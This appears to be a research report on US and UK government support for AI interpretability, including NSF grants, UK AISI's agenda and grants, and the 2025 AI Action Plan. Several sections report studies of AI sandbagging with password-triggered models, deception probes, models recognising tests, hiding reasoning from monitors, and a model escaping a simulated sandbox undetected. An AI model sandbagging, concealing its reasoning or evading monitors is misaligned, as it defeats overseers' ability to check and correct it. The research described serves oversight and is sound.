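NSF pays the grant in stages. According to HigherGov, it committed $1.6 million at the start and had raised this to $6.2 million by August 2025, with the project due to run until April 2028. Spread over four years, the full $9 million comes to $2.25 million a year, so the American government was funding mechanistic work at only a little more than the rate DARPA had paid each team in its explainable AI (XAI) program.

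Bau's project is clearly about the inside of the model, yet neither NSF's announcement nor the award description contains the word "interpretability", "explainability" or "mechanistic". Officials used the phrases "black box" and "internal mechanisms" instead. Later, in July 2026, George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) reported that Ziyu Yao, a computer scientist there, had won $674,100 from NSF over five years, and called her subject mechanistic interpretability. A keyword search would find Yao's grant but miss Bau's, which is 13 times larger.

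### Orders and reports from Washington

President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. The order is only loosely connected with the Deep Inference Fabric. NSF's programme director for the project said that studying what makes language models safe and secure fitted the order's goals, but this does not show that the grant resulted from the order. The Trump administration had revoked the order by the end of January 2025, and a replacement order, White House (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The Northeastern grant evidently survived, since the sum committed to it had nearly quadrupled by August 2025.

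In May 2024, four US senators from both parties published a roadmap for AI policy, which recommended that the government work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. In December, a task force of 24 members of the House of Representatives published a long report with recommendations. Both documents were advice to Congress and could not create a programme or instruct an agency. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, also published a strategy that year.

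The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024) was a stronger kind of document, because a president can use such a memorandum to set research priorities for agencies. President Biden addressed it to the secretaries of defence, commerce and energy, among others. It came after the British government had named mechanistic interpretability, the White House science council had called for interpretability research, and NSF had funded work on model internals.

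### The first mention, the first money and the first priority

The table sets out the documents that matter most for the order of events.

| Date | Document | Words used | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST's risk management framework | Explainability, interpretability | Qualities of a trustworthy system | Mention |
| February 2023 | NSF's call for safety research | "Interpreting" a model's internal logic | Model internals, as one eligible approach | Funded programme |
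| March 2023 | British AI white paper | Explainability | A principle for regulators | Mention |
| May 2023 | US national research plan | Explainability, interpretability | Mostly users' understanding | Stated priority |
| October 2023 | British discussion paper | Mechanistic interpretability | Model internals | Mention |
| November 2023 | UK AISI's founding paper | None of them | Testing and safety research | None |
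| May 2024 | NSF's grant to Northeastern | None of them | Model internals | Funded programme |

The British discussion paper was probably the first state document to mention mechanistic interpretability by name. It came out a few days before Executive Order 14110 and "Emerging processes". If a description without the name is enough, NSF was first, eight months earlier. It asked for methods of reading a model's internal logic to catch behaviour that tests would miss. That is much closer to what mechanistic researchers do than DARPA's 2016 call, in which work on internals was optional and served explanations for users.

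The first public funding is harder to date. By the late 2010s, DARPA was paying Charles River Analytics to probe the inside of neural networks as part of a project on explanations for users. Of the programmes discussed here, NSF's 2023 programme was the first to offer money for reading a model's internals as a safety measure, though none of its first 11 awards visibly went to such work. The safest date to give is May 2024, for the Deep Inference Fabric, the first large public grant in this period that was wholly about model internals. Ordinary NSF grants to individual professors may well have supported similar research earlier, under titles that wouldn't turn up in a search for "interpretability".

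Which document came first depends mostly on how interpretability is defined. The US government made interpretability a priority before the AI Action Plan of July 2025, since its research plan had called for work on it in May 2023. But the 2023 plan did not endorse mechanistic research, because its definition of interpretability led to the study of communications. The firmest American commitment to research on model internals before 2025 was a grant that did not use the word "interpretability".

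## What have the British and American safety institutes done on interpretability?

UK AISI's 2023 founding paper did not mention interpretability, but by mid-2026 the institute had a research team that used white-box methods and had helped fund outside work on them. Its American counterpart, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025, focused much more on testing what models can do. The British institute is interested in interpretability largely because its own behavioural tests are informative only if a model would behave the same way outside them, and the newest models often infer that they may be in a test.

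### From testing to technical solutions

UK AISI spent 2024 mostly on evaluations. In May it published results on how well leading models handled cyber, chemical and biological tasks, and how well they worked as agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Later that year, it and the American institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. *Updates on AISI's work* lists UK AISI's posts with one-sentence summaries, and none of the 2024 summaries mentions interpretability. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

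In March 2025 UK AISI announced that it would also work on solutions. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it warned that AI capabilities were growing much faster than the means of making them safe. It was hiring for one team to counter misuse and two, on control and alignment, to counter the loss of human control over AI. Interpretability came under alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI named "interpretability for worst-case guarantees" as one of three problems that alignment methods must solve together. The others were how to reward good behaviour that humans can't easily judge, and how to get a model's best performance when it helps people supervise other AI.

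Training can keep a model's average error low, but it doesn't control where the remaining errors fall. A model that gives one wrong answer in a thousand may be tolerable if its mistakes are random, but it is dangerous if they all fall on the few requests where a wrong answer would switch off a safeguard. UK AISI wanted a way to guarantee that errors have no such pattern. This is a lot to ask of interpretability, which could explain only parts of what a model does, because a guarantee must also cover the unexplained parts.

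The March statement still makes interpretability a stated priority, if a modest one, because a government body said in its own name that it wanted to fund this research. It came four months before the American AI Action Plan. UK AISI had also just set up a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and non-profits, though the fund was not specifically for interpretability.

Two months later UK AISI published a much longer document, *Our Research Agenda*. It has sections on five kinds of risk, from cyber misuse to human influence, two on measuring models' abilities, and three on solutions: safeguards, control and alignment. It has no section on interpretability, and the word appears only twice, both times under alignment. One passage suggests using interpretability to check that a model has tried enough different behaviours during training. The other describes a narrower goal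 for interpretability researchers, finding the inputs that would make a model behave maliciously, which would be useful even if they never decoded the whole network.

The section on autonomous systems also discusses white-box methods. UK AISI was particularly worried about sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides how capable it is. It was testing probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and wanted to compare them with black-box methods because each might have advantages. It also wanted to prepare for models whose written reasoning is missing or unreadable.

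Evaluations were far more prominent in the agenda than interpretability. The institute had built more than 80 automated tests for cyber skills alone, and it planned new tests in almost every risk area. On this evidence, interpretability in May 2025 was a tool that several teams might use, but it was not any team's main subject. The agenda is a public summary, though, and UK AISI said it could not publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive.

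### The questions in the Alignment Project

The institute gave interpretability more attention in its grant programme, the Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the fund would cover alignment, control and interpretability, and that it launched a week after the White House called for similar funding. A week is too short to set up an international fund, so the British programme is very unlikely to have been a response to the American plan.

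UK AISI's programme page, *Interpretability*, sets out four groups of problems for applicants. It is much more specific than anything the British government had previously published on interpretability, and it is clearly about the internal workings of models.

Lie detection comes first. Researchers can already train a probe on a model's internal activity during honest and dishonest statements, then use it to score new answers. But it is hard to know what the probe has learned. It may track whether a statement is false, or what the model expects the user to believe, rather than whether the model intends to deceive. A probe that works on today's models may also fail on more capable ones. UK AISI asks whether there is any "universal" lying mechanism that a very advanced system could not avoid using when it deceives someone. If there isn't, a detector may catch only the kinds of lie its designers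 thought of.

Using a lie detector in training creates a further problem. If a developer penalises a model whenever the detector fires, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. The detector's readings would improve in either case. UK AISI notes that this can happen by accident if information from the monitor leaks into training. It suggests combining probes with deliberate interrogation, using questions to pin down a particular claim and the probe to look for signs of lying that a convincing answer would hide.

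The next group is about methods that will still work on future models. Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, and the features they find can have "holes". For instance, a feature that responds to words beginning with L might not activate on "lion" because another feature already covers lions. Anyone using the first feature to monitor a model would miss those cases without knowing it. More capable systems may also use concepts that people don't have. UK AISI proposes practising on systems that are already superhuman in one domain, such as chess programs, to see whether the methods can extract anything a person can understand.

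It could be harder still to deal with future models that do much of their reasoning in internal states, without turning it into words. Researchers often work out what a feature means by looking at the words that activate it, and they would have less text to look at. This would be awkward for UK AISI if interpretability, which is supposed to be the alternative to reading a model's written reasoning, got harder just as that reasoning disappeared.

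The third group concerns changing a model's internal activity while it runs. UK AISI says no such technique has yet proved reliable, but it describes several uses that would directly help people who test models. Testers might suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, restore the full ability of a model that is sandbagging, or remove leftover refusals from a model whose safety training has already been taken out, to find out what it knows about biological weapons. UK AISI is also interested in rewriting the test until the internal signal of test awareness falls, rather than changing the model.

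The last problem is the search for malicious inputs that the May agenda had described. A tester can try millions of prompts without finding the one that makes a model go wrong, so UK AISI asks whether the model contains enough information to work out what that prompt would look like. Existing methods can adjust a text until it strongly activates a chosen internal pattern, but it is unclear how well they extend to the features found by sparse autoencoders, or whether they can keep the rest of the prompt intact. A solution would let developers train a model on situations much closer to those in which it would otherwise go wrong.

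### Who paid, and for what

The fund grew from £15 million at its launch to £27 million by February 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a grant range of £50,000 to £1 million and reports that over 60 projects received money in the first round, which works out at roughly £450,000 each. Applicants could also get computing resources and advice from the institute's researchers.

British taxpayers provided only part of the money. The coalition includes UK Research and Innovation and the British research agency ARIA, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and several AI companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first group of grantees and the addition of OpenAI and Microsoft, which Computer Weekly covered in *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft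 boost*. Companies that develop frontier models were therefore helping a government institute pay for research on how to keep such models safe. Because the funding was shared, £27 million is a poor measure of what the British state spent. The total also doesn't show how much went to interpretability, which was one of several research areas.

The Alignment Project meets the test for a funded programme because researchers could apply for a stated sum to study the inside of models. Unlike NSF's 2023 call, it also gave interpretability its own page and list of questions. It is unclear whether the funding will continue. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect the fund to reopen in summer 2026, but the project's main page now says a similar programme is unlikely that year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

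### The Model Transparency team

UK AISI also employs people to do this work. Its job advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, with a June 2026 deadline, describes a Model Transparency team led by Joseph Bloom that studies why AI systems are becoming harder to oversee and what can be done about it. The team's subjects include models that detect when they are being evaluated, written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer, and new model designs that could hide more of that process.

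The team uses both black-box and white-box methods. The advert lists probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's internal activity. These tools are meant to find misalignment that doesn't show in behaviour. Team members also review companies' arguments that a model is safe, sometimes before the company decides whether to release it.

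UK AISI advertises "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs". A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working through a problem, and companies often show their customers only a summary. With traces from several companies, the team can compare how much different models reveal, which no single company is well placed to do. But traces don't record the network's internal activity, and the advert doesn't mention access to the parameters of closed models. The experiments it describes use open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters, so the team may read the private reasoning of the best models while practising its interpretability methods on weaker ones.

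### A test with hidden answers

The team's best-documented white-box work is an experiment on sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were hiding their ability, and on which tasks. Most of the researchers worked at UK AISI, with others from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

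The red team made two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, from the same open-weight Llama model. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model on a wide range of tasks unless its input contained a password. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles, and its "password" was a small change in formatting. The passwords let the red team prove that the models could still do the tasks.

The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched between languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of the small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing badly.

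In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use deception probes. It classified one model in five correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

The probes were right about Cedar. Their deception scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the small trusted model the blue team used for comparison, and the difference held across many tasks. The blue team noticed this but did not trust it, because it had no clean way to correct for Baobab's double negatives, which had also triggered the probes, as the red team intended. The probes failed on Oak, though the blue team knew from its own checks to ignore them there. These results suggest that a method can provide useful information without helping an auditor who can't tell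 when to trust it.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and was allowed to train the models. It repeatedly trained each model it examined on a single correct solution to a task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team became 96% confident that Cedar was sandbagging. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly. It was only narrowly right about Maple, which it judged 49% likely to be sandbagging, because the rules counted anything up to 50% as a judgment that the model was honest. The team also lost confidence in its earlier, correct judgment of Oak. Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time to try it.

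This result is better evidence for giving auditors access to a model's parameters than for interpretability, because training on one example requires that access but no understanding of how the model works. The training is also an imperfect test, since honest models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Sparse autoencoders were tried only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. They revealed some suspicious features, but Taylor and colleagues could not say whether these would have kept the blue team from accusing honest models.

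The main game had only five models, the easier trial had five, and there was one blue team, so the results are too limited to serve as detection rates. The red team trained the sandbagging in directly, which made detection harder in one way, because a model that decided for itself to sandbag might discuss the plan in its written reasoning. However, the rules barred the red team from training its models specifically to evade white-box detectors, which UK AISI's grant page lists as an open problem. The probes may therefore have faced an easier test than they would against a determined opponent.

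### Models that know they are in a test

The institute's later work explains why it continued with methods that had done only moderately well. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts and found more than twenty ways in which people could lose the ability to check what AI systems are doing. It reported that models that recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour were already threatening some audits. It called white-box methods a "promising backstop". Some companies had started to use simple probes in products, but the more advanced methods were still experimental. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, added that existing methods largely work on today's systems, and that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure it.

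In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls monitorability a priority research area.

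Several of the results are about written reasoning, which monitors can rely on only to the extent that models need to write their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping a chosen subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. That experiment tested what models can do on request, and the institute gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

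Another test measured whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can access, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

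For a testing institute, the most important finding is that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. According to 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

A model may suspect a test without writing so, and even a model that mentions a test may not behave differently because of it. White-box methods can help show whether awareness of a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), describes Anthropic's attempt to find this out. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internals during each conversation, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of the test was connected to a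 choice the model made. The connection was strong enough to count in 43% of the conversations with Mythos 5.2, 36% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% with Opus 5.

This figure is more useful than the 96%, but it doesn't show whether the tests can be trusted. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The evaluation is probably sound if a model becomes a little more polite when it suspects a test, but it has failed if the model drops a plan to deceive someone. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator would want to reduce that awareness inside the model and run the test again, and UK AISI's grant programme lists this kind of intervention as an unsolved problem.

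### The American institute before and after its renaming

The US AI Safety Institute's strategy of May 2024 had three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good safety practices, and to support organisations working on AI safety. Interpretability was not a separate goal. It could have been part of the first, but the institute's work on that goal was mainly testing and evaluating models and writing guidance for developers.

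In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mandate focused less on safety and more on national security and competition. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with companies, test models for abilities that could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, develop guidelines and standards, and compare American AI systems with those of foreign rivals. Interpretability was not among these tasks, and it had not been part of the institute's earlier mandate.

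One of the new tasks Lutnick gave CAISI was to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor works like the hidden triggers in the Carnegie Mellon project, so an ordinary test is likely to miss it. White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, would be a natural way to search for one, especially in the many Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download. But Lutnick asked for evaluations and left the choice of method to CAISI. Its clearest link with interpretability came later, through DARPA's AI Forge.

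The two institutes have kept working together since the change of name, though on their older work of assessing models. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. According to UK AISI's summary, the main finding was that the model's cyber skills trailed those of the leading closed American models.

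## What did the 2025 US AI Action Plan say about interpretability, and why?

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary gave CAISI a list of tasks that did not include interpretability. On 23 July the White House gave CAISI a supporting role in a new interpretability programme. The programme was one of three recommendations in a short passage on page 9 of the AI Action Plan, headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The heading also covers AI control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it has aims its developers did not intend, and adversarial robustness, which means resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail.

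### The passage on page 9

In the plan's text, which AGORA reproduces, the White House wrote that people understand little of the inner workings of frontier systems, and that specialists who know in general how a language model works "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It argued that this can make a system's behaviour hard to predict, and that an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence, national security or other work where lives are at stake. It concluded that breakthroughs in the three fields would let the country make fuller use of AI in national security.

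The weakest step in this argument is from explanation to prediction. A buyer can often predict how a machine will perform by testing it enough, without knowing why it works. The step is more convincing for frontier models because behavioural tests cannot cover every vulnerability, as the British government pointed out in 2023. In a war, the enemy would look for the vulnerabilities that testers missed.

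The White House recommended three actions:

- DARPA should lead a technology development programme, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF, to advance interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness.
- The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan should prioritise fundamental advances in the same three fields.
- The departments of defence, energy and homeland security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should coordinate an AI hackathon initiative. Talented people from American universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

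None of the plan's recommendations is about interpretability alone. DARPA could follow the first one while spending nine-tenths of the programme's money on robustness. The hackathon has the weakest connection to interpretability, since students could do most of the testing by typing prompts into a chatbot.

### What the White House left out

The passage includes no funding figure. Dean Ball drafted most of the plan while he was an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving, he explained that the plan's actions were meant to be ones agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets. The lack of a figure is therefore not evidence that the White House cared less about interpretability than about the plan's other subjects. But DARPA was left to find the money in its own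 budget or ask Congress for more.

The lack of a deadline is more worrying. Ball said in the same interview that the parts of executive orders that agencies carry out are the ones with deadlines. The plan is already weaker than an executive order, and it set no date for anything on interpretability. In the next passage, on evaluations, the White House at least wanted CAISI to host meetings twice a year.

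The White House did not define interpretability either. The plan's diagnosis combines the mechanistic question of how a model works inside with the older explainable AI question of why it gave a particular answer. The diagnosis is clearly about the inside of the model, but the recommendations would allow research on either question, so readers could supply their own meaning. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, praised the plan for investing in "mechanistic interpretability", although the word "mechanistic" does not appear in the plan's passage on interpretability.

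Finally, the passage places no duties on companies, such as explaining their models, publishing what they know about them or letting outside researchers examine them. This fits the plan's general hostility to regulation, but the White House could have taken the milder step of attaching an interpretability condition to government contracts. Elsewhere, it recommended a similar condition under which the government would buy language models only from developers who ensure their systems are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias".

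The plan helps outside researchers indirectly. In a separate passage, the White House encouraged companies to release open-weight models and called such models essential for academic research, which often requires access to a model's parameters. The passage does not mention interpretability, but interpretability research depends on that access more than most fields do.

### The requests of March 2025

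President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 and gave officials 180 days to produce it. The government asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 responses. CSET listed continued federal research into interpretability among the ideas from prominent respondents that the White House adopted, but did not say who had proposed it. Respondents differed widely in how much they asked for.

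The submission closest to the plan's final text came from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. In its 15 March submission, IFP (2025) argued that reliability problems, including the lack of any view into how systems reach their decisions, were holding back the military's use of AI. It also argued that public money could change the direction of AI research even if it was a small share of total spending, because companies were spending mainly on commercial applications.

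IFP wanted an interpretability project, as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, to systematically map how models process information to produce their abilities. It suggested running the work through defence agencies, because they need reliable models of their own and want to understand their adversaries' models. The military and intelligence agencies would specify what kinds of interpretability they needed. The government would then offer prizes for new techniques, or promise to buy any solution that met its criteria.

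The White House's reason is very similar to IFP's, as is its choice of a defence agency to lead the work. But the plan lacks IFP's ambition and its methods of payment. One of those methods, an advance promise to buy, would have required officials to write down what a successful interpretability tool does, and the plan contains nothing so specific.

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, also asked for lasting funding for projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, for a working group on "Interpretability and Control Standards" at NIST, and for dedicated computing resources from NSF and the energy and defence departments. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, since David Bau directs the Deep Inference Fabric and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work.

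Bau and colleagues mainly argued that China had taken the lead in the latest interpretability work without having the best AI. Researchers who wanted to study models that reason at length before answering were working on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI did not let outsiders see the internal calculations of its own, better models. Bau and colleagues did not want American companies to give their parameters away, so they proposed a standard under which outsiders could run code inside a company's secure system to inspect the calculations without copying the model.

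That proposal would have solved a problem that the White House did not address. A DARPA programme can fund more researchers, but they can't apply white-box methods to a closed model unless its owner gives them access.

Other groups showed much less interest in interpretability. Stanford HAI (2025), an institute for human-centred AI, mentioned it once, as an example in a general call to fund basic research. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, made 26 recommendations and did not use the word. It asked for a stronger AI Safety Institute to help the country lead in the science of AI reliability, and argued that businesses would fully adopt AI only when it could avoid major errors. That argument is related to the White House's point about unpredictability, but a government could act on it with better testing alone.

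### An essay, a memo and a draft

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, which cites the essay repeatedly, Amodei argued that each advance in interpretability makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. He compared the field to medical imaging. The memo also credits him with the idea of requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. The Action Plan does not include that requirement, whether or not the White House drew on the essay.

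The memo makes three recommendations. The one closest to the Action Plan is that officials make interpretability a "strategic priority" when they next revise the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. According to the memo, the White House budget office would then tell agencies to align their budgets with the research plan, agencies such as DARPA and NSF would include interpretability in their requests to Congress, and Congress would decide whether to fund it. If that is right, the Action Plan's recommendation about the research plan could have mattered as much as the DARPA programme, because it offered a route to new funding in several agencies.

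The memo's other two recommendations were that the government make research agreements with companies and interpretability organisations to find and fix weaknesses in systems for high-stakes use, and that it favour interpretable AI in its purchasing. The White House included neither in its interpretability passage. The memo acknowledged that a purchasing preference would require a way to rank systems by interpretability, which nobody yet had.

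The similarity between the memo and the Action Plan is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The memo has no date, but it uses the name CAISI, so its author must have finished it in June 2025 or later. It refers to the research plan as still to come and doesn't mention the Action Plan, which suggests a date before 23 July. Ball told Statecraft that by late April the draft Action Plan was already about 75% the same as the published version.

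There is also a simpler explanation for the likeness. According to IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), the government had asked in April for ideas for the new research plan, so anyone with a favourite subject had reason to propose it. The White House also used the research plan this way in the Action Plan's passage on the science of AI, where it said that the research plan should reflect another of its priorities. All three earlier research plans, from 2016, 2019 and 2023, called for work on explainability.

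| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January | President Trump orders the Action Plan |
| March | IFP, Bau and colleagues, Stanford HAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation make their submissions |
| April | Amodei publishes his essay, and the government asks for ideas for the next research plan |
| Late April | The draft Action Plan is about 75% the same as the final text |
| June | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
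| June or July, probably | The Federation of American Scientists memo appears |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the Action Plan |

The 75% refers to the whole plan, so the interpretability passage could have been a late addition. The recommendation for a DARPA programme names CAISI, so at least that sentence was added or changed late. Ball says he sent each agency the passages that concerned it, and that an agency named in one recommendation also got the others under the same heading. The defence department, the commerce department and NSF should therefore have seen all three interpretability recommendations, and they had about two and a half months to ask for changes.

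### Where the idea came from

The plan's official authors were Michael Kratsios, who ran the science office, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, but it is Ball who has described the drafting at length. In the interviews with Statecraft and The Cognitive Revolution, he explained why he thought interpretability mattered, but did not credit the passage on it to any submission, company or essay.

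Ball's reason was military. He told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability and control were deeply important for the armed forces. As an example, he described using o3, an OpenAI model, which could tell that he had worked on AI policy in the White House. He didn't think anyone understood well whether this changed its answers to his questions about AI policy, and he expected DARPA to invest significantly in such questions.

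This supports the view that the passage continued a long-standing interest of the defence department. DARPA justified its explainable AI programme in 2016 by citing the needs of soldiers and analysts who have to rely on a machine, and the National Security Commission on AI repeated the argument in 2021. The White House gave the same reason and chose DARPA to lead, and it could have done both without a new essay or submission.

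The old defence argument had come to include some of the AI safety field's concerns, so continuity doesn't explain everything. Ball worried that a model might recognise the person it was dealing with and adjust what it told them. That is closer to UK AISI's worry about models that recognise a test than to anything in DARPA's 2016 call. The term "AI control" also comes from recent safety research.

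Ball himself is the most likely person. He said he had done most of the research for the plan before he joined the White House, and he advised anyone taking a policy job there to work out their ideas beforehand because they would have no time to develop new ones. In November 2024 he had published an article on what the new administration should do, described by his Statecraft interviewer as a roadmap for taking AI safety seriously. He had spent the previous year writing about AI full time, in regular contact with people who cared about these questions.

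That makes influence from the March submissions less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ball read many of them and found a small number extremely useful, though the example he gave was about power for data centres. He also met hundreds of people while preparing the plan. IFP had better access to him than most. The Statecraft interviewer works there and was on the same trivia team as Ball. Ball also knew the institute's proposal for data centres on federal land well enough to argue with it, so he could easily have known its interpretability proposal too. The overlap in reasoning makes IFP the best candidate for outside influence, but no statement by Ball or IFP confirms it.

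The evidence that AI companies persuaded the government to include interpretability is weaker. Amodei's essay came out in the same month as the nearly complete draft, so it had little time to shape the text, though he and others at Anthropic had been making similar arguments for years. CSET traced parts of the plan to company requests. It linked the threat to withhold federal funds from states with burdensome AI rules to several large companies' complaints about differing state laws, but it drew no such link for interpretability. Companies still had reason to like the passage, since it offered public research on a problem they all share and required nothing of them. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball later announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on frontier AI policy, but that is poor evidence of what influenced him in the spring of 2025.

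The research results of 2024 and 2025 probably mattered mostly because advocates for more funding could cite them as evidence of progress. The White House cited none of them and stressed how little anyone understood. Among the advocates, IFP thought the field might be close to meaningful theoretical breakthroughs. Bau and colleagues described how researchers had extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion. A call for "breakthroughs" would have sounded much less realistic in 2023, when the British government could still say that mechanistic work had explained only toy models.

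Politics inside the Republican Party may also have helped. Ball said that many on the right had recently dismissed worries about AI alignment as left-wing doom-mongering. But some of them also suspected that chatbots were biased against conservatives, and that suspicion soon leads people to ask how anyone can tell what values a system has and whether it will do what it should. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he described the drafting as a search for a path that would hold different coalitions together. Interpretability research fit easily because generals, safety researchers and critics of Silicon Valley could all want it for their own reasons, and it did not require a new regulation.

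The most plausible account is that an adviser who already took AI safety seriously revived a familiar defence argument, and that policy groups provided support and perhaps some of the reasoning. The dates, the text and Ball's military rationale are documented. The rest is inference, and Ball gave his rationale only after the plan had been published and well received. Earlier drafts and the agencies' comments on them would be much better evidence.

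### Praise and criticism

Ball had expected critics to call the plan reckless, and the reviews surprised him. CSET reported a largely positive early reaction, and Labenz noted that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had endorsed the plan. The good reception helped because agencies didn't have to follow the plan. Ball told Statecraft that it gave the plan prestige inside the administration, and that in his last weeks there more people wanted to help carry it out.

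Among the plan's supporters, Americans for Responsible Innovation put the most emphasis on interpretability. The group had not used the word in March, but after publication it wrote that a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness was central to the plan. That is an overstatement, because the call takes up one of the plan's 30 subsections, by CSET's count, and three of its more than 90 recommendations. The plan also names no sum, so the investment can't yet be called major. The group was right that the White House treated the opacity of AI models as a national security problem and not just a technical curiosity.

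The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a more critical article, *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch*, on 28 July. It puts interpretability first among the "high-stakes gaps" that the plan overlooks. The article describes research in which models deceived people or schemed against them, and a warning from researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that models' reasoning could become too compressed for people to read. It argues that if the country deploys AI faster, it must also learn to understand AI faster.

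The word "overlooks" misdescribes the plan's text, which puts interpretability in a heading, and the White House made the same diagnosis as the article. The article concedes that the plan acknowledges the problem, and it calls the partnership between DARPA, CAISI and NSF "a start". But it argues that the response is too modest and that the country needs a dedicated national effort. It doesn't mention the research plan or the hackathon, so it makes the response look slightly smaller than it was.

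The complaint about modesty is fair. The article also notes that about a third of the plan's recommendations have no lead agency, that the plan sets no timelines, and that it is unclear whether there will be new money. The interpretability passage has all of these faults. Only the technology programme has a designated leader. The hackathon involves five government bodies and an unspecified number of academic partners, but nobody is in charge, so each is likely to wait for the others. The recommendation about the research plan names no agency, although the White House gave that job to its science office elsewhere in the document.

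DARPA, the only agency with a clear assignment, acted on the recommendation almost a year later. When it introduced AI Forge, it quoted the recommendation and gave its page number (DARPA, 2026).

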